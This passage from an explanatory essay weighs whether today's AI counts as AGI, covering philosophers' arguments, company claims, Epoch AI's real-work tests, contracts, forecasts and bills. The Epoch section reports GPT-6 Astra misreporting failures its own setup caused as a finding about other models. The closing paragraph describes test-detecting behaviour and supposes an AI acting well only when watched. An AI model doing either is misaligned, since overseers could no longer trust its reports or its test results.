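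They also answer the objection about goals only briefly. They accepted that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner replies on Daily Nous that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. The oracle example shows that we would call such a system intelligent, but not that its intelligence would be general, which was the point in dispute. However, Conner offers his requirement only as a plausible idea, and it may be too strict. An employee who never started a project but could carry out any project that somebody else proposed would seem to have plenty of general intelligence.

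The argument about learning is weaker. Critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to become one is "just as good a chess player" as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but most people would guess that the faster learner was more intelligent, or at least more talented. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so the reply works only for readers who already accept a definition based on skill instead.

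Elisa Freschi argues on Daily Nous that the gap in learning between babies and models is so large that babies must be recognizing patterns, while models rely on sheer quantity of data. The gap is real, but quantity can't fully explain what today's models do, because GPT-6 Astra learned most levels of the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the typical person.

Chen and colleagues respond to concerns about models' false statements, known as hallucinations, by noting that people also have false memories and perceptual illusions. Freschi answers that models make a completely different kind of mistake. Another reader suggests a more useful difference, that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions she is unsure about, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. This objection is fair because researchers can test people and machines in the same way, by comparing how confident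 they are with how often they are right.

Another objection is that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things work. The reply in *Nature* was that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. This makes a vague requirement testable, but the result depends on which questions researchers ask. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model, for example, would seem to have a world model if asked only where a planet would go next, but not if asked what force acted on it.

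### Old examples and new problems

Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, another discussion of the *Nature* article among philosophers, addresses the objection that models only recombine what they have read. One contributor sees strong theoretical reasons to believe that models can only interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have seen, not extrapolate beyond them. The contributor adds that most of what people do, even in science, is also interpolation. If so, models' inability to extrapolate would rarely matter.

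Another contributor doubts that the distinction still makes sense, because texts can differ in so many ways that nearly every new question lies outside the training examples in some respect. The contributor thinks it is more useful to look inside the models for the methods they use, as researchers did when they found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes.

A third objection is that the training text is incomplete. According to one contributor, legal scholars have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written decisions, and judges don't write down everything that influences them. This seems to be a limit on what models know, but it is a weak argument against human-level intelligence, since law students have human-level intelligence too.

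One contributor to the discussion updates the old comparison with flight. The contributor points out that models have far more data, memory and energy than any person, and likens the argument in *Nature* to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. But the projectile can't steer, land or take off again, and someone who uses this comparison should be able to name similar things that a language model can't do.

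### Does the method rule out intelligence?

Feser mainly objects that a definition based on abilities can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he has found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Feser thinks the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another, and that skill in mathematics or language is only a result of this capacity.

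Chemists can settle the miner's question with a further test, but Feser's definition provides no such test for machines. On his view, a machine that seems to reason from one proposition to another might only be imitating reasoning. He rules out real reasoning by comparing AI to stage magic. We know that David Copperfield's illusions aren't magic, however impressive they become, because he produces them by sleight of hand and similar methods. Feser argues that computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meanings. He therefore denies that we need to weigh evidence about whether they are intelligent.

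The comparison assumes that we know which methods can produce intelligence as surely as we know that sleight of hand isn't magic. Neurons also respond only to physical and chemical signals, so the same argument would count against people unless the human mind is more than a brain. Feser believes it is, but he defends that view elsewhere, and the argument gives anyone who doesn't share it little reason to agree with him. Two of his readers asked what computers would never be able to do if he was right. Another replied that they had missed the point, because a machine would not understand what it was doing, however impressive its behavior. If that is Feser's view, no experiment could settle his disagreement with Chen and colleagues.

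The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more modest argument on Daily Nous. He starts with a lookup table like Block's, then challenges the principle of judging machines as we judge people. He argues that when we talk to a person, we know a human brain is producing the answers, which is also evidence of intelligence. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognize fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if we knew many people had been making convincing fakes.

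This is the best reply to the fairness principle, since machines may have unintelligent ways of producing good conversation that people lack. But that is a reason to demand more evidence from machines, and the expert-level results in *Nature* provide some of it. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

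Kenny Easwaran traces the dispute to Chen and colleagues' assumption that people have general intelligence, which sets aside Gopnik's view that nobody does. If Gopnik is right, it is a mistake to ask whether machines have it too, although we could still ask whether they match people on a given list of tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the question more than the answer, and objects that the *Nature* article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

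### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, perhaps with this model, and considered Astra's ability to operate a computer particularly important. The following Monday, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so both men had a commercial interest in the claim.

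Brockman was less definite in a longer conversation, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognize, but that it hadn't turned out that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This claim depends on other people's definitions, and he did not say what those were or how he knew them.

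The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning as it works. Brockman thought it was a detail whether a model stores what it learns in its parameters or in notes, as long as the whole system learns and adapts. By that standard, a model with good notes has a kind of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, might not accept notes as a substitute. The disagreement is partly about whether to count the harness as well as the model.

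The AGI Society, an organization for researchers in the field, examined both announcements a week after the release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a level of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. The society therefore compared Astra with many previously proposed tests, including Turing's, the coffee test and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

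The evidence was uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. If one machine proves theorems and another drives a car, neither has both abilities. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. A contributor to Leiter Reports had raised a related problem in February by asking what "it" refers to when people ask, "Is it intelligent?" The word could refer to a model, one conversation with that model, or everything the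 company runs. Anyone who calls a system general should say which of these they mean.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark Brockman had cited, considered Astra meaningful progress but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

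Walsh is probably right, since even the best models in Humanity's First Exam made some mistakes on questions that most people find easy. But such mistakes refute only the claim that Astra matches every human ability. Chen and colleagues' definition covers almost all cognitive tasks, and the one in OpenAI's charter covers most economically valuable work, so both allow a few silly mistakes. An eight-year-old can also fail at many things that Astra does well.

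Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions of AGI. She told Information Age that the charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgment, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not been shown to be AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a reason to reject both Brockman's claim as it stands and a flat denial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

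### People who said yes earlier, or still say no

Some people thought the announcements came years late. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time had already achieved generality. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower than modern machines but, unlike its predecessors, could be programmed for many purposes.

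As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that a calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but poor at most things. Predicting the next word of any text takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so Agüera y Arcas thinks a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Musser notes that people work differently, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their ability to do mathematics or play chess intact.

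Two researchers who helped establish AGI as a field told Musser what they still found missing. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. Like Chollet, he is asking for efficiency, but his bar is far too high for human-level intelligence because no human meets it. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and thought it lacked a creative spark. Few people can do everything Goertzel can, so a system limited to his abilities could still be more capable than most people. The lack of a creative spark is a more serious objection, but it is hard to check without specifying what such a spark would produce.

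### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks usually consist of easily graded tasks, unlike most jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) therefore gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Graders judged the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

None of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When analyzing a data center, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

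*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a similar study by the group in October, explains what the percentages mean. Each result was graded against a list of the things a human employee would be judged on. A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the list, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The study used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its top scores were also 65%, for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

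Hong and colleagues caution that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the points it gained may have been the easy ones. The models were good at clearly defined work, such as coding, and worse at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

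The first mistake is more revealing, because Astra could evidently run an experiment but did not check whether its own setup had caused the strange result. People make this mistake too, but a careful researcher who found that a fifth of the runs were blank would check the settings first. Benchmarks with fixed questions rarely test this kind of judgment, because the people who write the questions have already set everything up properly.

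The October average also leaves out one of the models' successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task makes sense if the goal is to find out which jobs still need people. But if researchers keep removing tasks that models can already do, the average can stay low while the models improve.

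### Would a typical person pass?

Epoch's standard is meant for trained specialists, so most adults would probably fail it too. Few people could plan a research project on AI, analyze a data center and design a publishable graphic. Even Epoch's own staff might not pass if each had to do everything. Suppose an office has five kinds of work, and an employee would score 100% on the kind she specializes in and 30% on each of the others. Her average would be (100 + 4 × 30) / 5 = 44%, well below the score of either leading model. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a system can outperform every individual in an office overall and still be unable to replace any of them.

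The study is therefore good evidence that the models can't yet take over Epoch's work, but only weak evidence that they are less intelligent than a typical person. To compare them with typical people, Epoch would have to give ordinary adults the same tasks, instructions and time. Repeating the test after several months of training would also help. A new employee who fails at first may learn the house style and stop making the same mistakes, and a single round of tasks can't show whether a model would do the same.

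*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) sets a bar close to Epoch's and reaches a similar conclusion. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This definition deliberately excludes physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

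### Verdicts under four definitions

We can test whether a disagreement is about facts or words by asking which new result would end it. If a model met Epoch's standard on every task, Mollick might drop the word "almost". Chen and colleagues would have no reason to change their verdict, since they think models reached human-level intelligence long ago, and neither would Feser, whose verdict doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

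The table applies this question to four definitions that do depend on what systems can do.

| Definition | Verdict on today's systems | What people still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks: can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can | Yes, if physical skills don't count | Mostly words: what "cognitive" covers and how many gaps "almost all" allows |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost | Mostly facts: how models compare with experts on each kind of task |
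| OpenAI's charter: autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown; much paid work is physical, and no model met Epoch's standard for its own work | Facts about how well machines do whole jobs, and words about which work is valuable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Not shown; GPT-5 scored 57%, and the 2026 models had no official score as of August | Facts about the untested models, and words about whether saved notes count as memory |

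## What depends on where the bar is set?

Disagreements over how to define AGI matter most when a contract, forecast or law depends on the definition. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have changed what the company owed Microsoft. The choice of definition can also move a forecast by twenty years, and under a bill in the US Congress, people could go to prison for building a machine that is too capable. Some risks, though, don't depend on whether anyone calls the machine intelligent.

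### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology have depended on what counts as AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this condition through the companies' later statements. The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes an OpenAI web page under which OpenAI's board decided when it had attained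 AGI, and Microsoft's licenses did not cover such a system.

OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding that a vague phrase applied. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would make that declaration too early.

The companies seem to have used a profit figure instead. Willison cites a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its earliest investors could receive. This is more exact than the charter's definition, but profit is a poor sign of intelligence. A dull program that every business needs could earn $100 billion even if a brilliant one with cheap rivals never did.

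On October 28, 2025, the companies took the decision out of OpenAI's hands. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Three things depended on reaching AGI:

- Exclusivity: until then, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and outside developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
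- Revenue: OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Research methods: Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran through 2032 and included any models that came after it.

Even an impartial panel can't make a vague definition exact. Fortune described OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI's charter does not limit the work to cognitive tasks, and it requires a system to outperform people, not just equal them. A machine that matched office workers but could not do physical work might meet Fortune's definition but not the charter's.

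A lot of money could have depended on such details. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI had owed Microsoft 20% of a yearly revenue of $50 billion, each year's delay in verifying AGI would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft would have had a reason to argue for a high bar and OpenAI for a low one, whatever either company believed about machine intelligence.

OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on February 27, 2026, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They replaced the arrangement on April 27. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, at the same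 percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

The April statement does not mention AGI. It gives the reasons for the new agreement as simplicity, flexibility and certainty. Fixed dates, such as the end of 2030, do provide certainty, because no panel has to decide whether they have passed. The clause also mattered less once Microsoft had given up its exclusive rights, because AGI could no longer end them. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want the exclusivity to end, since Amazon, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing, planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. The companies have not explained publicly why they dropped the clause, but they could write a workable contract without agreeing on what AGI is. No payment depended on whether Brockman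 and Huang were right when they said that September that AGI had arrived.

### How the definition moves a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. For the survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which ran from April 20 to May 11, AGI meant a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

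- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the human labor.

The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which each group gave a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' median date would be around 2057. A 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance under the assumption, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and 62.5% is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

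The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is not quite the same as asking when it will exist. If panelists raise their standards as machines improve, as many people did with chess, they will agree later, even if the technology arrives when expected.

The same panel expected a narrower ability much sooner. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In the same weeks, the same groups gave dates about twenty years apart for two milestones that a headline writer might call "human-level". The narrower forecasts may already be too cautious. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% success rate on tasks of just over three hours, about the length the panel had expected for the end of the year.

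*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures, sets a different bar, the "Automated Coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's simplest model starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. One of the forecasters estimates that they now work twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

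5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

The group's full model puts the bar at 32 times instead, which gives 5 × log₂(31 / 1) ≈ 25 months. Raising the bar by 60% delays the date by only about four months. When an ability grows exponentially, the exact level of the bar has little effect on the date. The choice of abilities on the list matters much more, because some may grow slowly or not at all.

The table lists these forecasts alongside two from the forecasting site Metaculus. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of the two Metaculus questions about general AI.

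| Milestone | Forecasters | Median or estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI Futures, 2026 | Mid-2027, if progress keeps to 75% of the pace in the group's scenario *AI 2027* |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2028 |
| Eight-hour software tasks, 80% success | Experts, spring 2026 | 2030 |
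| "General" AI | Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Not all of these differences come from the definitions. AI Futures assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, and its members may also expect faster progress than the institute's panel does. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a group's forecast can change just because different people are forecasting. The gaps within the institute's panel and within Metaculus are better evidence of how definitions affect forecasts, since each gap is between forecasts made by largely the same people.

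Even careful forecasters can use two bars at once. A footnote in the institute's article defines AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is stricter about whom a system has to beat, but it does not require success in every occupation. OpenAI's leaders have gone further and given a date without a definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point. They could then choose a definition that whatever they have built already meets.

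### Laws with and without a bar for intelligence

Lawmakers can regulate advanced AI without deciding what counts as intelligent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses "artificial intelligence" as the name of a technology, but a developer's duties depend on computing power and revenue. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

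A company can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply, but it can't know how intelligent the model will be. Revenue doesn't measure intelligence either, but it identifies companies that can afford to comply.

California's threshold is set in computing power, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. An equally capable model would then fall below the threshold, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it to cover such models.

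The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, uses both approaches. The Act would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed for human in Jones and Bergen's experiments, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A new model trained with that many operations would fall under the pause but not under California's law.

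The permanent ban depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the sponsors changed the definition within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, defined superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

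Under the earlier wording, the philosophers' dispute over the *Nature* article could have ended up in court. A prosecutor could have cited Chen and colleagues, who think that today's models match people across a broad range of tasks, and the defense could have called Feser. The later wording sets a higher bar, but a court would still have to decide which people and which tasks to compare. Researchers can't agree how to make that comparison, which makes it a weak basis for the prison sentences of up to 20 years that Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

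The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the bill bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of these are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can do both. The piece concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems, and adds that people could face criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations.

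The sponsors want to stop advanced development for now, so they may not mind if the ban applies to new models. But it also covers possessing and deploying a system, which would affect models that people already use. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) objects to the sponsors' first announcement for a different reason. He supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but considers the proposal as a whole excessive. The bill has not become law.

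A ban on particular traits has one advantage over a limit on computing power, because it targets what makes a system dangerous. But words like "greatly" are open to dispute. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason notes that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great". Lawmakers could avoid that argument by specifying a figure and a way to measure it.

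LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes another federal bill, whose compliance rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill uses the vague standard later, when officials assess, among other things, whether a system could match or exceed human cognition in most domains. If they misjudge that, the likely result is an unnecessary assessment rather than a prison sentence.

### Harm without understanding

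In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so recipients can check who sent them. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and that finding it took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

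Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. If a 128-bit key has only 64 bits of real strength, an attacker needs 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

The designers had to know whether the attack worked, but they didn't need to know whether Mythos understood it. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody was harmed. If banks had been using it, criminals could have exploited the weakness whether the model had found it by insight or by trial and error. Viruses have killed millions of people without understanding anything, so showing that a machine isn't intelligent doesn't show that it is safe.

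The risk depends partly on how much it cost to find the attack and how much the researcher contributed. A criminal gang could afford to spend $100,000 looking for another one. Far more people could repeat the work if a beginner could have guided the model than if it took a leading cryptographer. We can assess the cost and how independently the model worked without settling whether it is intelligent.

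### What understanding helps to predict

Whether Mythos understood its attack affects what cryptographers should expect next. If the model found a peculiarity of HAWK by chance, other signature schemes are as safe as before. If it understood a weakness in the kind of mathematics behind HAWK, schemes built on similar mathematics may also be vulnerable.

Performance alone can predict how a system will do in situations like those in the test. If it handles 1,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases, because a system that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds even for a lookup table. But the calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. The program that recognized horses by a copyright tag would have kept doing well on photographs from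 the same collection but failed on horses without the tag. Once researchers knew the program relied on the tag, they could predict that failure before seeing it.

Knowing what a system relies on is more useful for this than deciding whether it "understands." Understanding also doesn't guarantee good behavior. Ofria's digital organisms stopped reproducing whenever they detected his test environment, which made them harder to judge from tests even though they understood nothing. A machine that did understand what a test was for could choose to behave well only while people were watching. Greater understanding could therefore make a system more capable in new situations while making its test results a worse guide to what it will do there.
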